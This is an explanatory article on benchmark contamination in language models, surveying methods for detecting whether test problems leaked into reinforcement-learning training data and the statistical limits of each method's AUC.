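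A new test is also a fair check only on models trained before it appeared. AIME 2025 was a fair check on Qwen2.5, which came out in 2024, but a model trained in 2026 could have seen the problems and many worked solutions. The same applies to AIME 2026, held in February, for models trained later that year. A new problem can also reuse an old idea, so a new test rules out memorised copies but not practice on altered versions of the same problem.

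### What laboratories say about their own scores

Developers can search their own training data, so they can give more specific warnings than outsiders can. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model in November 2025, Anthropic warned that reworded AIME problems had remained in its training data after filtering. The card includes an answer in which the model reached the correct result through incorrect steps, as it might if it had memorised the result.

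In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its checks for memorisation had flagged some SWE-bench problems for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model kept its lead over its predecessor when those problems were excluded. Reporting scores with and without flagged problems is more useful than a general warning about contamination, although its usefulness depends on the checks finding most of the leaked problems.

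OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in February 2026 for two reasons. First, leading models from several companies could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes, which suggested that the models had trained on them. Second, many tasks had faulty tests. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

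Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct bug fixes, while leaks can raise them by helping a model pass without working out the fix. A leak can even help a model pass a faulty test, if the test requires a detail that appears only in the original solution. Near the top of the scale, a higher score on such a benchmark may therefore be a sign of memorisation.

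## Detecting leakage from the reinforcement-learning stage

Asking a model to complete cut-off problems detects leakage when the model has memorised their text. RLVR doesn't train the model to memorise text, so detecting a leak at this stage requires different evidence. Researchers treat this as membership inference, which means deciding whether a given problem was in a model's training data (a member) or not (a non-member).

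A detector gives every problem a score. Researchers usually summarise its accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

### Tests based on the probability of text

Older detectors look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability. One uses perplexity, which is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gives every token 1/10. Low perplexity suggests that the text was in the training data. Another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, such as the lowest 20%. New text nearly always contains a few words that the model gives low probability, and training on the text raises those probabilities. Suppose a model gives the name "Beth" a probability of 0.001 in a word problem it hasn't trained on and 0.2 in one it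 has. The log-probability rises from −6.9 to −1.6, which noticeably raises the Min-K% average even if the probabilities of the other words hardly change.

Pre-training raises the probability of the training text, which is what likelihood-based contamination tests detect. RLVR changes the probabilities of the model's own rollouts, which differ each time the model attempts a problem and which outsiders don't have. Outsiders can test the wording of the question or a published solution, but RLVR doesn't train the model to reproduce either.

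In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and with *DAPO*'s algorithm, then applied the older tests to reference solutions. They also tried subtracting the model's scores from before RL training, and scoring eight answers sampled from the trained model. The AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that RLVR can change a model's behaviour on members without making them easier to find with probability-based tests.

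*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is a large exception. It tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on problems from the model's RLVR pool and on similar problems the model had not trained on. The eight most effective detection tests, all based on token probabilities, had an average AUC of 0.90 on GSM8K problems and 0.74 on MATH problems.

The GSM8K result probably reflects an earlier training stage. Before RLVR, OLMo 2 had also trained on GSM8K's training split as ordinary text, and the same tests averaged 0.88 on that data. Shi and colleagues instead attribute the high scores to the type of data, because purpose-built mathematics problems were the easiest to detect in both stages where they tested them. Under either explanation, a probability-based test can detect training data in a model trained with RLVR without showing that RLVR caused the signal. The cause may not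 matter to someone who only wants to know whether the model trained on the test at all.

### Self-Critique

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, looked for a trace that RLVR itself might leave. Training on a problem tends to narrow the range of answers the model gives to it. But answers to unseen problems narrow too, so a confident answer is weak evidence. Their method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can get away from its first answer when asked:

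1. Give the model the problem and have it answer, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. Show it the problem and that answer, and ask for a different line of reasoning or another solution.
3. Compute the entropy at each token of both answers. Entropy measures how undecided the model was about the next token. It is 0 if the model was certain and 0.69 if it was split evenly between two options.
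4. Compare the two lists of entropies, with a penalty if the answers differ in length.

The formula for entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens. The final score is:

score = cosine similarity × (length of shorter answer / length of longer answer)

The program adds zeros to the shorter list to make the lengths equal. If the first answer had entropies of 0.1, 0.7, 0 and 0.5, and the second had 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, the cosine similarity would be 0.81. Multiplying by 3/4 gives a score of 0.60. A high score suggests that the model stayed on the same path despite the request and so may have trained on the problem.

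Comparing position by position makes the score sensitive to small shifts. Suppose the model's predictions are uncertain only at the second and fourth tokens of one answer, and the other answer is the same except for an extra token at the start. The uncertain tokens in the other answer are then the third and fifth, so the cosine similarity is zero.

Self-Critique requires token probabilities, but using only the three most probable options at each token lowered the AUC by about 0.01 on each of two benchmarks. The prompt must also include the model's first answer. When Tao and colleagues asked for an unusual solution without including that answer, detection fell to near chance.

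#### Results on planted problems

To test the method, Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA by planting problems in reinforcement-learning pools. They added 15 of the 30 problems from each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 to a pool of about 46,000 mathematics problems. They also planted 50 puzzles from each of two logic datasets and kept another 50 from each out of the pools as non-members. Knights & Knaves (K&K) puzzles involve characters who always lie or always tell the truth, and SAT puzzles ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. Each planted problem appeared two or three times.

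| Detector | Average AUC, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average AUC, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Min-K%++, a normalised version | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| CDD, similarity of repeated answers | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Recall, change in probability after unrelated text | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Change in entropy after unrelated text | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

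The AIME results are very uncertain. Self-Critique's AUC on AIME 2024 was 0.72 for the Qwen model, based on 15 members and 15 non-members. A standard approximation for the variance of an AUC, A, with m members and n non-members is:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With A = 0.72, they are 0.563 and 0.603, and the variance is 2.00/225, or 0.0089. The standard error is therefore about 0.09, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.90. This interval barely excludes 0.5, the value expected from guessing, and includes values that would indicate an excellent detector.

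The logic puzzles give tighter estimates. For an AUC of 0.67 with 50 members and 50 non-members, the formula gives a standard error of 0.05, which matches what Tao and colleagues found by resampling their SAT results. If the four benchmarks are independent, the average of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04, so Self-Critique clearly beat chance on this model. But these standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

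#### Attempts to repeat the result

Other groups have had less success with Self-Critique. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained the same two models on K&K and SAT, following the RL-MIA design. Their AUCs for Self-Critique ranged from 0.43 to 0.54, whereas Tao and colleagues had reported 0.63 to 0.67. If the test sets were similar in size, the average gap of 0.16 is too large for the choice of puzzles to explain, so details of the training or implementation may matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues also found an average AUC of 0.47 for Self-Critique on OLMo 2's RLVR and preference-training data.

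Leakage from the reinforcement-learning stage may be harder to detect when the model has already seen the problems in pre-training. Tao and colleagues planted half of the GSM8K test split in the reinforcement-learning pool of a small Qwen model that had probably seen much of the benchmark in pre-training. The detector Self-Critique had an AUC of only 0.59. Its AUC rose to 0.88 on the tenth of problems with the weakest signs of pre-training exposure, but did not improve on random subsets. The detector may therefore be least useful on old public benchmarks, where suspicion of leaks is greatest.

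### Comparing many answers

A newer test needs no token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model for about six epochs and found that its answers to a given problem became more alike, especially in the algebra. They then grouped each problem's answers by similar reasoning, using about 50 training problems and 50 unseen ones. All the answers fell into one or two groups for 45% of the training problems, compared with 22% of the unseen ones.

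The detector Min-kNN Distance samples 32 answers to the same problem and measures the edit distance between every pair, which is the share of the text that must change to turn one answer into the other. It then takes each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest. If ten answers each differ from their nearest neighbour in 20% of the text, and the rest differ by more, the score is 0.2. A low score suggests that the problem was in the reinforcement-learning training data.

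Using only the smallest distances accounts for a model that has settled on two or three solutions instead of one. The average over all pairs would be high if those solutions looked different.

The detector's average AUC across eight models was 0.70, compared with 0.51 for Self-Critique. Four of the models were released ones, such as *DAPO*'s, and the other four were those that Zhang and colleagues trained on K&K and SAT. In a separate test on another model, the detector's AUC was higher on mathematics (0.80) than on code (0.69), perhaps because a program can be written in more ways.

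Rewording the problems from *DAPO*'s pool lowered the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71. A detector that still works after rewording would be useful for finding semantic duplicates, which text matching often misses. But rewording doesn't change a problem's difficulty, so the AUC would also barely change if the detector were partly picking up differences in difficulty.

### Looking inside the model

In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal representation of a problem (the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads the text) rather than its answers. They hypothesised that the representation of a memorised problem changes unusually much when information is missing but unusually little when the problem is reworded.

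For each problem, a language model writes similar ones with different numbers. It then blanks out one key fact in each, such as a length, and rewords the incomplete versions. LaRA takes three measures at every layer:

- Representation Shift Magnitude is how far the representation moves when the fact disappears, relative to the similar problems. If it moves by 6 units and theirs move by 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the value is 2.
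- Directional Collapse is the cosine similarity between the direction of that movement and the average direction for the similar problems.
- The Representation Stability Index is how much the representation varies across reworded versions of the incomplete problem, again relative to the similar problems. A low value means that the representation is unusually stable.

LaRA combines its measures into a single score. It standardises each measure at each layer by subtracting the median for a set of clean problems and dividing by a robust estimate of their spread. It then reverses the sign of the stability index, because low values are supposed to indicate memorisation, and averages all the values. A higher score counts as stronger evidence of a leak.

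Gwak and colleagues tested three released models, with 30 members and 30 non-members for each:

| Model | LaRA | Perplexity | Self-Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

LaRA did well on one model out of three. With so few problems, each of its AUCs has a standard error of about 0.06 to 0.08.

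It is also uncertain what the score detects. In a separate analysis of LIMR, Gwak and colleagues report that members had lower directional values than non-members and that, as training continued, members also had more variable representations. Both findings are the reverse of the scoring rule's assumptions. The Eurus results also need checking because two tables disagree. In the main table, the AUC rises from 0.63 to 0.68 and then 0.70 over two further epochs of training, but another table gives the order as 0.68, 0.70, 0.63. Only the first order supports the claim that the signal grows with training.

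### When members and non-members differ anyway

A membership test should compare problems that differ only in whether the model trained on them. In LaRA's main experiment, the members were older problems from each model's training pool, and the non-members all came from AIME 2026. A detector could separate the two groups by source, date or difficulty.

Gwak and colleagues tried to match difficulty by choosing olympiad-level members, but one of their examples is to find the percentage by which $8.50 exceeds $5.50. In their data, the members and non-members also differed before reinforcement learning. Given five attempts per problem, the base model behind Eurus solved 8 of the 30 members and 1 of the 30 non-members.

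On Eurus, a detector that flagged every problem the base model could solve would have an AUC of (1 + 8/30 − 1/30)/2, or 0.62. That is almost the same as LaRA's 0.63, even though this detector would find no trace of reinforcement learning. For LIMR, the same calculation gives 0.60, well below LaRA's 0.80, so this crude measure of difficulty can't explain that result.

Zhang and colleagues' tests on released models have the same weakness. The members came from each model's training pool, while the non-members came mostly from hard competitions. Perplexity had an average AUC of 0.67 on these models but 0.53 on the models trained for the experiment, where members and non-members were the same kind of puzzle. Much of perplexity's apparent success therefore probably came from the choice of problems. The average for Min-kNN Distance fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68.

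This criticism predates RLVR detectors. According to Shi and colleagues, Duan and colleagues warned in 2024 that differences in date between members and non-members can inflate the scores of membership tests. Das and colleagues made the problem easy to check with a "blind" test, a classifier that sees the text but never the model. If the classifier can tell members from non-members, a detector that scores well on the same data may also be relying only on differences in the text.

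The best reply is to match members and non-members and see whether the tests can still tell them apart. Shi and colleagues did this for OLMo 2, matching word frequencies and length throughout, and date and quality where they could, until a blind classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52. The best tests still had an average AUC of 0.68 across all types of training data, so membership does leave a signal. That figure may be slightly too high, because they also removed candidate non-members that shared many phrases with the training data, and the ones they kept might be less predictable for that reason alone.

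Poor matching can make a detector look better or worse. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching members to non-members, the AUC on mathematical web pages rose by 0.29 for perplexity but fell by 0.31 for Zlib, a related test that adjusts for how compressible the text is. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reported AUC therefore can't correct for a mismatch.

Gwak and colleagues also ran a fairer test of LaRA, using K&K and SAT puzzles for both groups. The AUC was 0.62 to 0.72 for Eurus and 0.78 to 0.82 for LIMR. This is much better evidence than the comparison with AIME 2026, although generated logic puzzles are very different from a varied pool of competition problems.

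### From an AUC to a verdict

An AUC of 0.7 is of limited use for judging a single problem. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 means their averages are 0.74 standard deviations apart. At that separation, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of non-members catches only 18% of members.

The chance that a flagged problem actually leaked depends on how many problems leaked. If 25 problems in a 500-problem test leaked, the detector would flag about five of them, along with about 24 of the 475 clean problems.

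| Share of test leaked | Leaked problems flagged | Clean problems flagged | Chance that a flagged problem leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 24.8 | 4% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 23.8 | 16% |
| 20% | 18.3 | 20.0 | 48% |
| 50% | 45.8 | 12.5 | 79% |

A flag is still evidence of a leak, since in the second row it raises the probability from 5% to 16%. That could justify checking the problem against the training pool, but not announcing that it leaked. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a problem did not leak, because the detector misses 82% of leaks.

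Judging whether a whole benchmark leaked is easier than judging a single problem because errors on individual problems average out. Suppose an evaluator compares the average score of a suspected test with that of an equally large set of matched, unseen problems. If every problem in the suspected test leaked, the expected difference is 2.9 standard errors for a 30-problem test and 11.7 for a 500-problem test.

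Partial leaks are harder to detect, even with a large test. If 10% of the 500 problems leaked, the average shifts by only 0.07 standard deviations, or 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. By the earlier formula, such a leak could still inflate the score by several points.

Poor matching is also more likely to produce a false positive in a large test. If the comparison problems differ slightly in difficulty, and this shifts the detector's average score by 0.2 standard deviations, a test with 500 problems would show a difference of 3.2 standard errors even with no leak. Adding more problems from the same two sources would make this false result more statistically significant.

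### Checks for whoever runs the training

The operator of a training run can avoid much of this guesswork. Only the operator has the full pool, the rewards and the intermediate models, and can decide in advance which problems to hold back. The evidence for the possible checks varies:

| Check | What it can show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Log every draw | Which problems the run used, and how often | Inference, though it needs only ordinary record-keeping |
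| Compare first-visit and repeat reward | Whether reward rises on problems the model revisits | Inference from the sampling arithmetic |
| Compare the model before and after training | Which problems its behaviour changed on | Documented by Liu and colleagues |
| Plant known problems | How often a detector is right on this run | Documented by Tao and colleagues as a research method; inference as a routine check |
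| Keep matched unseen twins | How much improvement is specific to the trained problems | Liu and colleagues document held-out problems from the same source; individual matching is inference |

#### Draws and rewards

An operator who logs the problems sampled during reinforcement learning can look up whether a benchmark problem was among them, at least for exact copies. The log should record each problem's text, the training step, the number of correct rollouts, and whether the algorithm discarded the group of rollouts, since discarded groups don't train the model. The operator still has to search the logged problems for reworded copies, as with any training pool.

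Because a rise from first-visit to repeat reward includes general improvement, the operator needs a control group. Suppose average accuracy on 50 leaked problems rises from 55% to 80%, while accuracy on 50 matched problems outside the pool rises from 54% to 66%:

item-specific gain = (80 − 55) − (66 − 54) = 13 points

Statisticians call this calculation a difference-in-differences, and Dai and colleagues use it to separate changes on members from changes on all problems. Here it removes the 12 points that the model gained anyway. If the change in accuracy has a standard deviation of 35 points across problems, the 13-point estimate has a standard error of 7 points. The operator would need about 200 problems in each group to halve the standard error.

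#### The model before and after

Comparing two versions of the model on the same problems has the best published support. Liu and colleagues developed a method called DIBA, which samples eight answers per problem from the model before RLVR and eight from the model after it. It records the success rate of each version and how far RLVR moved the token probabilities. One of its measures is the average of this quantity over the tokens in the trained model's answers:

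r − log r − 1, where r = probability before training / probability after training

The measure is zero if a token's probability stayed the same. If the probability rose from 0.5 to 0.8, r, the old probability divided by the new one, is 0.625 and the measure is 0.095. A classifier then learns how to combine the measures from known members and non-members of the training set.

DIBA's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across two model sizes and two algorithms. Members and non-members all came from the test split of MATH or a variant of it, so source is much less of a concern than in LaRA's main experiment. The results depended heavily on whether the model had anything to learn from a problem:

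| Problems | GRPO, 3B | DAPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved, before and after | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Never solved, before or after | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| All others | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

This fits how GRPO works, since a problem that the model always solves adds nothing to the reward-driven update and leaves little for a detector to find. Failing to detect such a problem is also less worrying, because the reinforcement-learning run probably contributed little to the model's ability to solve it.

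The training runs lasted up to 60 epochs. DIBA performed near chance early in training and improved as the gap grew between the model's higher accuracy on training problems and its accuracy on held-out ones. A run that visits each problem only once or twice might leave too little for DIBA to detect. DIBA's false alarms were mostly easy problems that the model had improved on without training on them.

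Liu and colleagues also report that DIBA caught 7% to 15% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That would make individual flags much more useful. If 5% of problems had leaked and the detector caught 10% of them at that rate, 84% of its flags would be right. But the evaluation had only about 500 problems, in which a 0.1% rate would produce less than one false alarm on average, so it can't show whether the true rate is 0.1% or several times higher.

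An outsider with the weights of both versions could run the same comparison, but the operator knows some true members and non-members from the run itself. Without those examples, the outsider has to train the classifier on another model. Liu and colleagues found that this worked fairly well between model sizes but less reliably between GRPO and DAPO.

#### Planted problems and unseen twins

Planting problems lets the operator measure a detector's errors on the run in question instead of relying on a published AUC. The operator could write 400 new problems, put a random 200 in the pool and hold back the rest. Random assignment means the two groups differ only by chance in source, date and difficulty. If ten of the 200 held-back problems exceed the detector's threshold, the false-alarm rate is about 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

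Some planted problems should appear once and others several times, to show how often the model must train on a problem before the detector can identify it. Testing only on new problems may overstate the detector's accuracy, since Self-Critique did much worse on GSM8K problems that the model had probably seen in pre-training. The operator could therefore also plant a random half of an old benchmark that nobody plans to use for scoring. Later training can weaken detection signals, so the operator should calibrate the detector on the final model.

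To make unseen twins, the operator writes a changed version of each test problem at about the same difficulty and keeps it out of training. If the final model solves 85% of the test problems and 70% of the twins, the 15-point gap suggests that it learned something specific to the test. Outside researchers built GSM1k as a similar check for GSM8K, but they matched the two sets as a whole. Matching problem by problem removes more of the noise.

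A small gap between the test problems and their twins is harder to interpret, because training on a problem may also help with its twin, as it did with the MuSR mysteries. The operator can check for this by adding a third group of problems from the same field with different templates. If the test problems and their twins both improve much more than this group, the model has probably learned the templates.
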